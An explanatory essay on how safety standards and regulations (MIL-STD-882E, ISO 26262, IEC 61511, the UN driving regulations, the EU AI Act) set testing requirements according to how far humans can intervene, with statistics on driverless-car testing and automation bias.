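The most dangerous systems would need more tests than anyone could run. Littlewood and Strigini's main example is the requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

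If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, she would first need to see it run without failing for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years for a single machine.

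Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults show up first and the rest are rare. In test data from a military-style command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

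Other evidence helps, but only a little. If a company's last eight systems all met their targets and nothing else is known about its methods, the next one has an estimated 9 in 10 chance of doing so, far below the near-certainty an airliner requires. A mathematical proof can show that software matches its specification, but the specification may not describe the real world correctly. Combining good methods with long testing gives more confidence than either alone, though still less than is judged necessary for an airliner. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing and recognises the same limit.

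In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

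That is the best case. Cars that are somewhat safer than human drivers will still sometimes kill someone, and proving that they are safer takes much longer.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
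| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because developers would keep changing the software during the test and human driving would change too.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated differently. It also has limited force against the figures in the billions, since a fleet driving 11 billion miles would be involved in roughly 100 deaths, enough for the approximation to work fairly well.

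Companies have since driven enough miles to measure common failures. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the full distance, those rates amount to about 64 crashes for Waymo and 203 for human drivers, a difference too large to be luck. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about half a death over the same distance, so the study provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

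"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimates that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of that distance. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, but serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so the combined figure may not show how deaths alone changed. The cars covered these miles while carrying passengers, so the evidence that might have justified removing the driver became available only after the company had done so.

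Kalra and Paddock concluded that it may be impossible to establish the safety of driverless cars before the public uses them, and called for pilot studies and for regulations that change as evidence comes in. Such regulations make up for missing tests at first by limiting where the cars may drive and how many may do so. Regulators can relax these limits as the cars drive more miles.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing a system's surroundings so that people need to rely on it less. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which a plant's designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that had to be safer than that also needed separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to support a claim that software fails no more than once in 10,000 uses.

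## Safety standards that set the amount of testing by how far a person can intervene

Engineers who build weapons, cars and chemical plants tied the amount of testing to human control years before the EU's expert group stated the principle in 2019. Their standards specify how much more work suppliers must do when nobody can intervene, which the EU principle does not.

### Control categories in the US military standard

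The US Department of Defense writes its safety standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), into contracts for weapons and other equipment. Under the standard, engineers rate most hazards by how severe and how probable an accident would be. For software, the department considers the probability of failure "difficult at best" to determine, so engineers instead use how much control the software has over the hardware. This avoids the problem Littlewood and Strigini described, that nobody can run enough tests to prove a very low failure rate.

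Severity has four levels. A *catastrophic* accident could kill or totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A *critical* one could cause permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital. A *marginal* accident makes someone miss at least one day of work, and a *negligible* one causes only minor injury.

The standard has five categories of software control:

1. *Autonomous.* The software controls hardware, and nothing can reliably detect a failure and intervene before an accident.
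2. *Semi-autonomous.* The software controls hardware, but there is time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. This category also includes displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
3. *Redundant fault tolerant.* The software issues a command that someone or something else has to complete, and several independent mechanisms guard against each hazard. Software that informs critical decisions also belongs here if it has similar safeguards.
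4. *Influential.* The software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. *No safety impact.* The software neither controls hardware that matters for safety nor supplies information about it.

Engineers combine the category with the severity to get a criticality index, where 1 is the most demanding.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
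|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work, which increases in steps as control over the software falls. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they can leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 the detailed design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

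### One hazard in different designs

Suppose software moves a mechanical arm that loads shells into a gun, and the arm could crush a crew member. The hazard is catastrophic no matter how the designers build the arm. If the arm moves too fast for anything to stop it, the software is autonomous and has index 1.

The designers could change the arm so that it moves only while a crew member holds down a switch, and add independent sensors that each stop it when someone is in the way. The software then belongs in the redundant fault tolerant category and has index 2. The engineers no longer have to analyse the code, but they must still analyse the requirements, architecture and design, and test the software in depth.

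If the designers had added only an emergency stop, the arm would have moved from autonomous to semi-autonomous, but the required work would have stayed the same because both categories have index 1 when an accident could kill someone. For a critical hazard, the same change would have lowered the requirement from index 1 to index 2.

Every catastrophic hazard requires in-depth software testing unless the software has no safety impact. For these hazards, less human control therefore mainly increases the amount of analysis required. According to an appendix, software with a less demanding index typically needs less rigorous testing too, but the amount of testing depends on the project.

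In *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), the US armed services' Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities turned these general demands into a task list. Many early tasks, such as tracing each safety requirement to the hazard it addresses, are the same at every index from 1 to 4. The customer and the developer may agree to drop tasks. The Authorities acknowledge that budgets and schedules may influence these decisions, but warn that such cuts will probably make the system less safe.

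If a supplier skips the work for index 1, the project manager must either pay for it or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk. Skipped work at index 2 counts as a serious risk. A representative of the equipment's future users must agree before anyone accepts either risk. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, explains that engineers who complete the tasks use the results to reassess the original hazard.

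When analysts draw fault trees, which are diagrams of how separate failures can combine to cause an accident, they must also set the probability of a software error to 1 unless evidence supports a lower figure. This rule comes from a military handbook quoted in slides from the NDIA, a defence industry association.

### Who or what intervenes

The "control entity" that may intervene need not be a person, and the standard's mandatory definitions do not cover the term. A semi-autonomous system can rely on "independent safety mechanisms". A loading arm that loses power when someone crosses a light beam may therefore get the same category as one with a crew member at a stop button.

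Under MIL-STD-882E, a system that no person can influence may face lighter requirements than one with a human supervisor if it has enough automatic safeguards. This makes sense for preventing accidents, because a light-beam sensor may catch more failures than a tired soldier. But it makes the standard only a partial example of the 2019 principle, which concerns human oversight.

Engineers assign the category from the design, based on what the software can do and what could stop it. Under the standard, the category doesn't depend on measurements of how often crew members release the switch in time, so it would stay the same even if a crew always taped the switch down.

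One definition also seems to contain a mistake. For displays that call for immediate action, it assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Taken literally, this means the operator never has time to spare, but the department presumably meant the opposite.

Elsewhere, the department relies on people only as a last resort. Designers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add engineered safeguards, then warning devices, and finally procedures and training. They should avoid using procedures and training as the only protection against catastrophic or critical accidents.

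An optional appendix is less cautious, because it counts a human action as equal to an automatic interlock. In its example, a software defect is a serious risk if one automatic interlock "or human action" remains to prevent a catastrophic accident, a medium risk if two remain, and a low risk if three remain. Three crew members reading the same faulty screen could count as three safeguards, unless the engineers checked whether they would fail together.

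### Later editions and AI

The latest edition in the GlobalSpec catalogue is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that the change dealt with harm to civilians. A technical group later found 62 gaps in the standard. In October 2024, a full successor, MIL-STD-882F, still needed a joint working group's recommendation and approval by the department's standardization council.

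Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, writes that AI is one of the topics planned for the successor. Mutuel, who works in a US Army safety office, thinks the current safety requirements are probably unsuited to AI. The office had begun to revise its own software rules, including the criteria for how much control a piece of software has.

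Mutuel separates AI decisions that a person can override from those that nobody can. The office expected that none of the systems it reviewed would make decisions that nobody could override. The standard's categories would not establish whether an operator could recognise a bad decision in time.

### Controllability in cars

MIL-STD-882E gives little detail on how to match safeguards to levels of risk, according to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025). The paper proposes using ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems, to support compliance. ISO 26262 also deals with human control more directly, because engineers who use it estimate what share of people could avoid an accident.

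Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each malfunction on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and reflects how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C1 to C3, and a higher number means less control. At least 99% of drivers or other road users can avoid the harm in C1, between 90% and 99% in C2, and fewer than 90% in C3.

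The three ratings together give an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest. If the risk is too low for level A, the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough.

For example, an electric steering motor might suddenly pull a car to one side. The result could be fatal (S3), and cars spend much of their time at speeds where this would be dangerous (E4). The level then depends on whether the driver can hold the wheel straight.

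| Controllability | Drivers who can avoid harm | Integrity level | Limit on dangerous hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Under 90% | D | 1 in 100 million hours |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | C | 1 in 10 million hours |
| C1 | 99% or more | B | 1 in 10 million hours (a recommendation) |

For software testing at level D, the standard also highly recommends a demanding method in which testers show that each condition in a program's decision can change the outcome by itself. It recommends this method less strongly at levels B and C, where testers can more easily justify checking only that every branch of the program has run at least once.

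The manufacturer could lower the level by fitting a weaker motor that almost any driver can resist. A software limit on the motor's force wouldn't count, because engineers have to rate the hazard as if the system's own safety mechanisms were absent. Otherwise a manufacturer could use a safety mechanism to justify less testing of that same mechanism.

The three ratings work like a sum, so one step down in either controllability or exposure lowers the integrity level by one. The boundaries between the classes are roughly a factor of ten apart, since drivers miss up to 10% of failures in C2 and up to 1% in C1. Reducing the failures drivers miss to a tenth therefore lowers the level about as much as making the dangerous situation a tenth as frequent. The formula for expected harm in the previous section implies the same trade-off.

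If a car has no driver, its engineers have to choose C3 unless other road users could avoid the harm, for example by braking. Choosing C3 for a severe and frequent hazard results in level D, which is consistent with the 2019 principle.

However, ISO 26262 applies only to malfunctions. A driving system may work as designed and still mistake a white lorry for the sky. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such errors, which are typical of AI.

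### Twenty drivers out of twenty

To test controllability, researchers put ordinary drivers in a simulator or on a track and trigger a fault without warning. They check, for instance, whether each car stays in its lane. Drivers expect the fault after experiencing it once, so each driver provides only one fully useful trial.

If all 20 drivers in a test succeed, the test shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 86% of drivers would succeed, since 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. The rule of three gives almost the same answer.

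The 20 drivers therefore don't quite prove that a fault belongs in C2, which requires at least 90%. That would take 29 drivers without a failure, and C1 would take 299. ISO 26262's guidance nevertheless accepts 20 out of 20 as suitable evidence for C2. For C1, which lowers the integrity level more than C2 does, the guidance says that testing enough drivers might not be feasible, so companies rely largely on expert judgement.

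A small test can also reject a good design. If 95% of drivers can handle a fault, the chance that all 20 drivers in a test succeed is about 36%. Testing more drivers and allowing a few failures would be fairer to the manufacturer and more informative, but also more expensive.

Even a large test shows only how drivers perform under its conditions. Testing volunteers who have been steering for ten minutes, with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, doesn't show how a commuter would perform after the car has steered itself for an hour, because the commuter may have let go of the wheel and looked away.

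### Credit for answering an alarm

In chemical plants and refineries, the person who intervenes is often an operator responding to an alarm. Safety analysts list the separate safeguards against an accident and estimate how much each one reduces the risk. By custom, they assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces the risk by at most a factor of ten, a catch rate of no more than 0.9. IEC 61511, the industry's international safety standard, sets the same limit for protection that relies on a plant's ordinary control system.

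Suppose the equipment that controls the level in a fuel tank fails once every ten years, and the company tolerates one overflow in 5,000 years. Its safeguards together have to reduce the risk by a factor of 500. If an operator provides a factor of ten, an automatic shut-off valve has to provide the remaining factor of 50, which puts it in safety integrity level 1. Without an operator, the valve has to provide all 500, which requires level 2, so the company needs a more reliable shut-off system and stronger evidence that it works.

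The limit prevents companies from justifying a poor valve by pointing to the skill of an excellent operator. This is sensible because a small error in estimating a very high catch rate matters a lot.

Car engineers assume a higher success rate for drivers than is assumed for operators, with class C1 assuming that at least 99% of drivers succeed. The difference is partly justified, because holding a steering wheel straight is close to a reflex, while an operator may have to work out which of several alarms matters and what caused it.

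Analysts normally count an operator as a safeguard only if she has enough time to respond, knows what to do and gets the alarm from equipment that is independent of the original fault. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England showed why independence matters. A gauge stuck while a tank was filling, and the alarms never sounded because they relied on the same gauge. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed.

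### Estimating human error

A fixed limit is the same for every operator, whereas human reliability analysis estimates how likely a particular person is to fail at a particular task. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US nuclear regulator, starts from an error probability of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out the response. Analysts then adjust these figures for conditions such as stress, training, available time and the design of the controls.

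Under normal conditions, the operator fails about 11 times in 1,000. If she has barely enough time, SPAR-H multiplies both probabilities by ten, and she fails about 11 times in 100, which is close to the customary assumption for alarms. If her display is also badly designed, SPAR-H multiplies the probabilities by ten again and predicts that she will always fail to diagnose the problem, even though her job title and her authority to shut down the plant haven't changed.

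An older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, also estimates how much one person's error raises the chance of another's. Suppose two operators each miss one alarm in ten. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same alarm one time in 100. If the second operator depends heavily on the first, perhaps because he trusts her judgement, the method estimates a (1 + 0.1) / 2, or 55%, chance that he misses an alarm she missed. Both would then miss 5.5 alarms in 100, and he would catch fewer than half of the alarms she missed.

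These figures are much less certain than they look. They rely heavily on expert judgement and on experience in nuclear plants, and two analysts may rate the same control room differently. The method is still useful for design because it shows which conditions are likely to matter most. In the SPAR-H example, giving the operator more time would reduce the chance of error far more than adding a colleague who repeats her mistakes.

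### Driver assistance and automated driving

United Nations rules for cars now have separate regulations for systems that a driver supervises and systems that drive by themselves. *UN Regulation No 171*, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2024), covers the supervised kind, driver assistance that steers, accelerates and brakes for sustained periods. It has been in force since 22 September 2024. According to its introduction, drivers are responsible at all times and must monitor the road and the system "permanently".

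The other is Regulation 185, on automated driving. It was adopted at a UN meeting in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, but is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and gave countries six months to object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027, later than the "roughly one month" reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

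| | Driver assistance (Regulation 171) | Automated driving (Regulation 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, at all times | The system, while it is active |
| Standard of driving | The driver remains responsible | At least that of a competent and careful human driver |
| Evidence before sale | Validation of the assistance system | An audited safety management system, and simulation, track and road tests |
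| Duties after sale | Monitoring of the system's operation | Continuous monitoring and reporting, with a data recorder in each car |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Expected to take effect in January 2027 |

The clearest difference between the regulations is the required standard of driving, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A manufacturer of driver assistance can leave some situations to the driver, but a manufacturer of automated driving has to show that the system can deal with everything it may meet while it is active.

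There is a parallel set of global rules for countries outside the UN agreement behind Regulation 185, such as the United States, Canada and China. These rules also require a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system can perform the entire driving task safely.

Driver assistance systems have their own requirements for validation and monitoring. *From UN R79 to UN R171* (2026) describes the UN's driver assistance regulation as also using the "multi-pillar" approach to testing, which combines several kinds of evidence. So the UN rules follow the 2019 principle, but manufacturers must still test systems that a driver supervises.

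The line between the two regulations has become less clear. In January 2026, a UN working party backed amendments that would let driver assistance start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), this could happen with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel elsewhere. Norway's representative worried that the changes could bring assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The working party sent the amendments to a vote in June.

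A separate proposal from April 2026 would let cars stop asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel on motorway-like roads, at speeds of up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) lists it as under review.

Such changes give drivers less to do while their legal duty to monitor stays the same. A system can therefore take over more and more of the driving and still count as driver assistance. The stricter requirements of Regulation 185 are a threshold rule. They apply either in full or not at all, depending on what the driver is supposed to do, even if she has stopped doing it.

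### Whether supervised cars carry less risk

The UN rules require more of automated driving than of driver assistance, but driver assistance doesn't necessarily cause less harm. A supervised car is safer than a driverless one only if its driver makes up for the weaker system. Some researchers argue that risk is highest at middle levels of autonomy.

Suppose a driverless car makes a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 miles, and an assistance system makes one every 1,000 miles. The assisted car is safer only if its driver corrects more than 99% of the system's mistakes. Class C1 in ISO 26262 has the same 99% boundary. To support such a claim for even one kind of mistake, 299 test drivers would all have to correct it.

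Crash investigations show that drivers often fail to intervene when they have time. In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system. The regulator found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

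Under ISO 26262's definition, many of these situations were probably easy to control, because the drivers had working brakes and several seconds to use them. But the drivers apparently weren't watching, and tests of alert drivers would not have predicted that.

NHTSA's figures do not give the share of Autopilot's failures that drivers caught, because nobody counted how often drivers intervened. The 211 crashes would be a small share of the failures if drivers had prevented 100,000 others, but about half if they had prevented only 200.

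Insurance data cover safe journeys as well as crashes, but they have not shown a clear benefit from partial automation systems. In July 2024, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported little evidence that these systems prevent crashes, based on studies of BMW and Nissan cars. But claims records do not show whether the driver had switched the system on, so they may hide a benefit or harm that occurs only while it is in use.

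The independent study of Waymo described earlier found that its driverless cars had about a third as many crashes per mile as human drivers. This figure is not directly comparable with the results for driver assistance, because Waymo operates in mapped areas of cities, while people use driver assistance mostly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. Waymo's cars also have more sensors and are professionally maintained.

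US rules require companies to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds before the impact, but not how many mitheir customers drove with it, so the reports alone do not give a crash rate. Some cars send data to the manufacturer automatically after a crash, while other manufacturers may learn of one only if a customer complains. A company that collects better data can therefore appear to have more dangerous cars.

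A fair test of supervision would compare the same software on the same roads, with and without a driver watching it. Companies collect some of this evidence when they test with safety drivers and later remove them. But the companies train and pay those drivers to watch the road, so even a good result would be weak evidence of how well a commuter who bought the system to make driving less tiring would supervise it.

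## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The US military standard lets a supplier do less safety work if people or devices can intervene before an accident. The EU's AI Act allows almost no such reduction. Companies that supply high-risk systems must both test them and make it possible for people to oversee them.

A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because its use is on a list covering eight areas, including recruitment, education, public benefits and policing. The Act divides duties between *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market, and *deployers*, who use it in their work.

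### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 sets the main requirement, which is that providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). Oversight by someone who can intervene only before release would fit the 2019 guidelines' definition of human-on-the-loop but would not satisfy Article 14.

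Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

Under the fourth paragraph, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things. The examples in the table involve a hypothetical recruiter who uses an AI system to score job applicants.

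| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it handles foreign degrees badly, and notices when it rejects everyone from one university |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She remembers that she may be agreeing with a score only because it is on her screen |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 is a rank, not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
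| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She interviews someone it rejected |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She halts the rejection emails without losing any applications |

Most of these abilities correspond to two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer: knowing when to act and having the power to do so. Article 14 doesn't require the recruiter to be rested or to want to intervene, and it sets no minimum share of errors she must catch. The provider only has to make the five abilities available to her "as appropriate and proportionate", so a system could comply even if she never used them.

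### Two people to confirm a match

The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

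The second person adds less protection if both tend to make the same mistakes. For example, they may be looking at the same blurred photo of a man who closely resembles the suspect. Requiring them to check the match "separately" should stop the second person from simply copying the first, but the photo could still mislead them both.

The second check also increases the number of correct matches rejected. If each person independently rejects 5% of the correct matches, the deployer loses almost 10% of them (1 − 0.95² = 9.75%). Neither person can find someone the system failed to match, because they see only the matches.

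The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police forces and border agencies are probably among the main users of these systems. A false match can lead them to arrest the wrong person.

### What the deployer has to add

The provider of an AI system can build a stop button, but the deployer chooses who is in charge of it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the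 authorities.

These duties address some of the failures that the European Data Protection Supervisor described. The Polish job advisers had too little training, and managers took away their authority by prohibiting overrides.

The advisers also had too much work, and Article 26 is vague about workload. "Necessary support" could include enough time for each case, but the deployer remains free to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures. Suppose a provider's instructions call for five minutes of review per application, and an employer gives one recruiter 300 applications to finish in a day. She would need 25 hours, so an inspector could argue that the employer has ignored the instructions. If the instructions ask only for "review by a trained recruiter", the inspector has a much weaker case.

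### More oversight for more autonomous systems

Article 14's third paragraph requires oversight measures that are "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The more a system does without a person's decision, the more oversight the provider has to arrange. This requirement mainly restores human control, whereas the 2019 sentence calls for more testing and stricter rules to compensate for the loss of control.

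For example, a provider may change its hiring tool to send rejections itself instead of only recommending them. To follow the 2019 sentence, the provider would test the tool on many more applications and perhaps bar its use for certain jobs. Under Article 14, the provider would have to strengthen oversight, for instance by holding every rejection for two days so that a recruiter can cancel it. The provider can build such measures into the tool, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

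Some systems act too fast for a person to approve each decision. For example, software may cut off a gas supply within milliseconds of detecting a leak. Article 14 does not let providers substitute extra testing for human oversight. On a strict reading, a provider could not lawfully sell a high-risk system that nobody can oversee effectively, however well it had tested the system.

A looser reading seems more plausible for the gas software. Engineers could oversee it effectively by checking its record every week, restoring the supply after a false alarm, and switching the software off if it became unreliable. This would be enough only if the provider had good evidence that the software rarely fails, so testing would again make up for some of the missing control.

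### Whether testing duties depend on human control

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market. Providers must set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance that suit the system's intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The systems must also have an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions, according to the Commission's *Article 15* page. The preamble also ties the appropriate level to the intended purpose, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74*. None of these provisions makes the amount of testing or the required accuracy depend directly on how much control a person has.

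The Act indirectly connects human oversight to the requirements a system must meet. Its definition of intended purpose includes the conditions of use, and a provider could make review by a recruiter one of those conditions. Article 9 also requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, taking into account the combined effect of the Act's requirements, which include human oversight.

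For example, if a recruiter reads every rejection and catches 80% of the mistakes, the provider could accept a tool that makes five times as many mistakes as one whose rejections nobody reads. The provider would then need only about a fifth as many tests without a mistake.

A provider that reasoned this way would be following the 2019 principle, but Article 9 does not require it to. The Act sets no numeric limit for the remaining risk, as Teichmann pointed out, so the provider largely chooses its own. The provider would also be relying on a recruiter who works for another company, and it may never have measured how often that recruiter catches the system's mistakes.

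Article 9 does connect testing to oversight in another way, because tests must ensure that a system meets all the requirements in that part of the Act, including those on human oversight in Article 14. Providers should therefore test whether people can oversee the system, as well as how accurate its outputs are.

### Listed systems that are not high-risk

Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use from the high-risk class. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, it must be meant for at least one of four kinds of task. The examples here come from the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and the Act's preamble.

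- *A narrow procedural task*, such as sorting school applications by the grade the child is applying for.
- *Improving finished human work*, such as flagging contradictions in a decision that an official has already written.
- *Detecting patterns in past decisions*, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's marking. The system must not replace or influence the teacher's earlier assessment without proper human review.
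- *A preparatory task*, such as showing a benefits officer which legal provisions are relevant.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict how reliable they will be at work. For other listed systems, the provider decides whether any of the four conditions for exemption from high-risk status applies, but it has to document its reasoning and register the system. The Commission wants these conditions interpreted narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

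Putting a person in charge of a system doesn't take it out of the high-risk class. In its draft, the Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, so it "has no effect on the classification". Human involvement can matter when applying the filter, but only as evidence about the system's task. For instance, if an official does the whole assessment herself, that helps show that the software only prepares her files. If the software recommends a decision on a particular case, the Commission does not consider its task preparatory, even if the official makes the final decision. The law firm Freshfields also identifies material influence on decisions as the common factor in the Commission's examples.

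This approach stops a provider from escaping the rules by adding an overseer who has only nominal control. But a provider whose overseers demonstrably catch 95% of failures gets no lighter treatment than one whose overseers catch none. The high-risk class is a threshold based on what a system is for, and its requirements don't scale with how much control people keep.

Human control matters more in deciding which uses belong on the list. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows eleven criteria that the Commission must consider before adding a use. One is how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it, and another is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. This is the closest the Act comes to the 2019 sentence, since less human control can lead to stricter rules.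 But those rules then apply to every system with that use, including closely supervised ones, unless the filter exempts them.

### Two recruitment tools

The Commission's draft gives the example of a tool that compares applicants with a job description, then scores and ranks them, for instance in a "top 5". Recruiters may review, override or add to its recommendations. The Commission still classifies the tool as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the recruiters' decisions.

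A recruiter who reads only the 30 applications that an AI tool ranks highest is in the same position as the housing clerk who signed a ranked list. If the tool misreads a career break and ranks a strong applicant 200th, her power to override it doesn't help because she never sees the application. To comply with Article 14, the provider might have to have the tool show her a random sample of low-ranked applications or flag those with unusual features.

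Another of the Commission's examples is a tool that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a searchable database for recruiters. The Commission exempts it because its function is clearly defined and limited, and it has no material impact on who gets the job. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, probably by mistake.) The exemption would not cover a tool that also scored the CVs for suitability.

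However, the exempt tool can also exclude someone without anyone noticing. If it misreads "2014–2024" as "2024", a recruiter who searches for people with five years' experience won't find that applicant. The Commission's reasoning works well when the tool works correctly, but errors in a harmless task can still cause harm. The exemption is easier to defend if such errors are rare and affect applicants roughly at random. By contrast, a ranking tool trained on past hiring decisions may disadvantage the same group every time.

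The Commission considers how people use a tool in practice, as well as their formal powers over it. One of its examples is software that runs background checks on job applicants. Human review is formally part of the process, but employers may reject applicants the software labels "high risk" before anyone reads their files. The Commission classifies this software as high-risk under the Act, and the filter that exempts some systems from that category doesn't apply because the software profiles people.

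### Automation bias in the law

Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it, especially when a system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions.

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hiring tool might show a large red score above each CV and make "reject" the default button, while the employer expects the recruiter to get through 300 applications a day. A warning in the manual wouldn't change the screen or the workload, and a recruiter who knows about automation bias may still have no time to read the CVs. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of only requiring awareness.

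Other parts of the Act partly answer this objection. Article 14 also requires suitable interface tools, and Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, as well as through information and training. If a provider could make recruiters rely less on the score by hiding it until they have recorded their own opinion, a warning alone would probably not be enough. Providers must also consider the training they can expect deployers to have and the likely context of use.

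Providers must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines partly in terms of foreseeable human behaviour. If a tool's instructions call for a genuine review of each application, approving the tool's output without reading anything could count as such misuse.

This reply works better for design than for working conditions. Article 9 covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce by developing or designing the system differently, or by supplying technical information. A provider can make its tool wait a minute before accepting a rejection, but only the employer can hire a second recruiter. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so courts or regulators would have to interpret "necessary support" as including a manageable workload.

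### Missing standards and postponed duties

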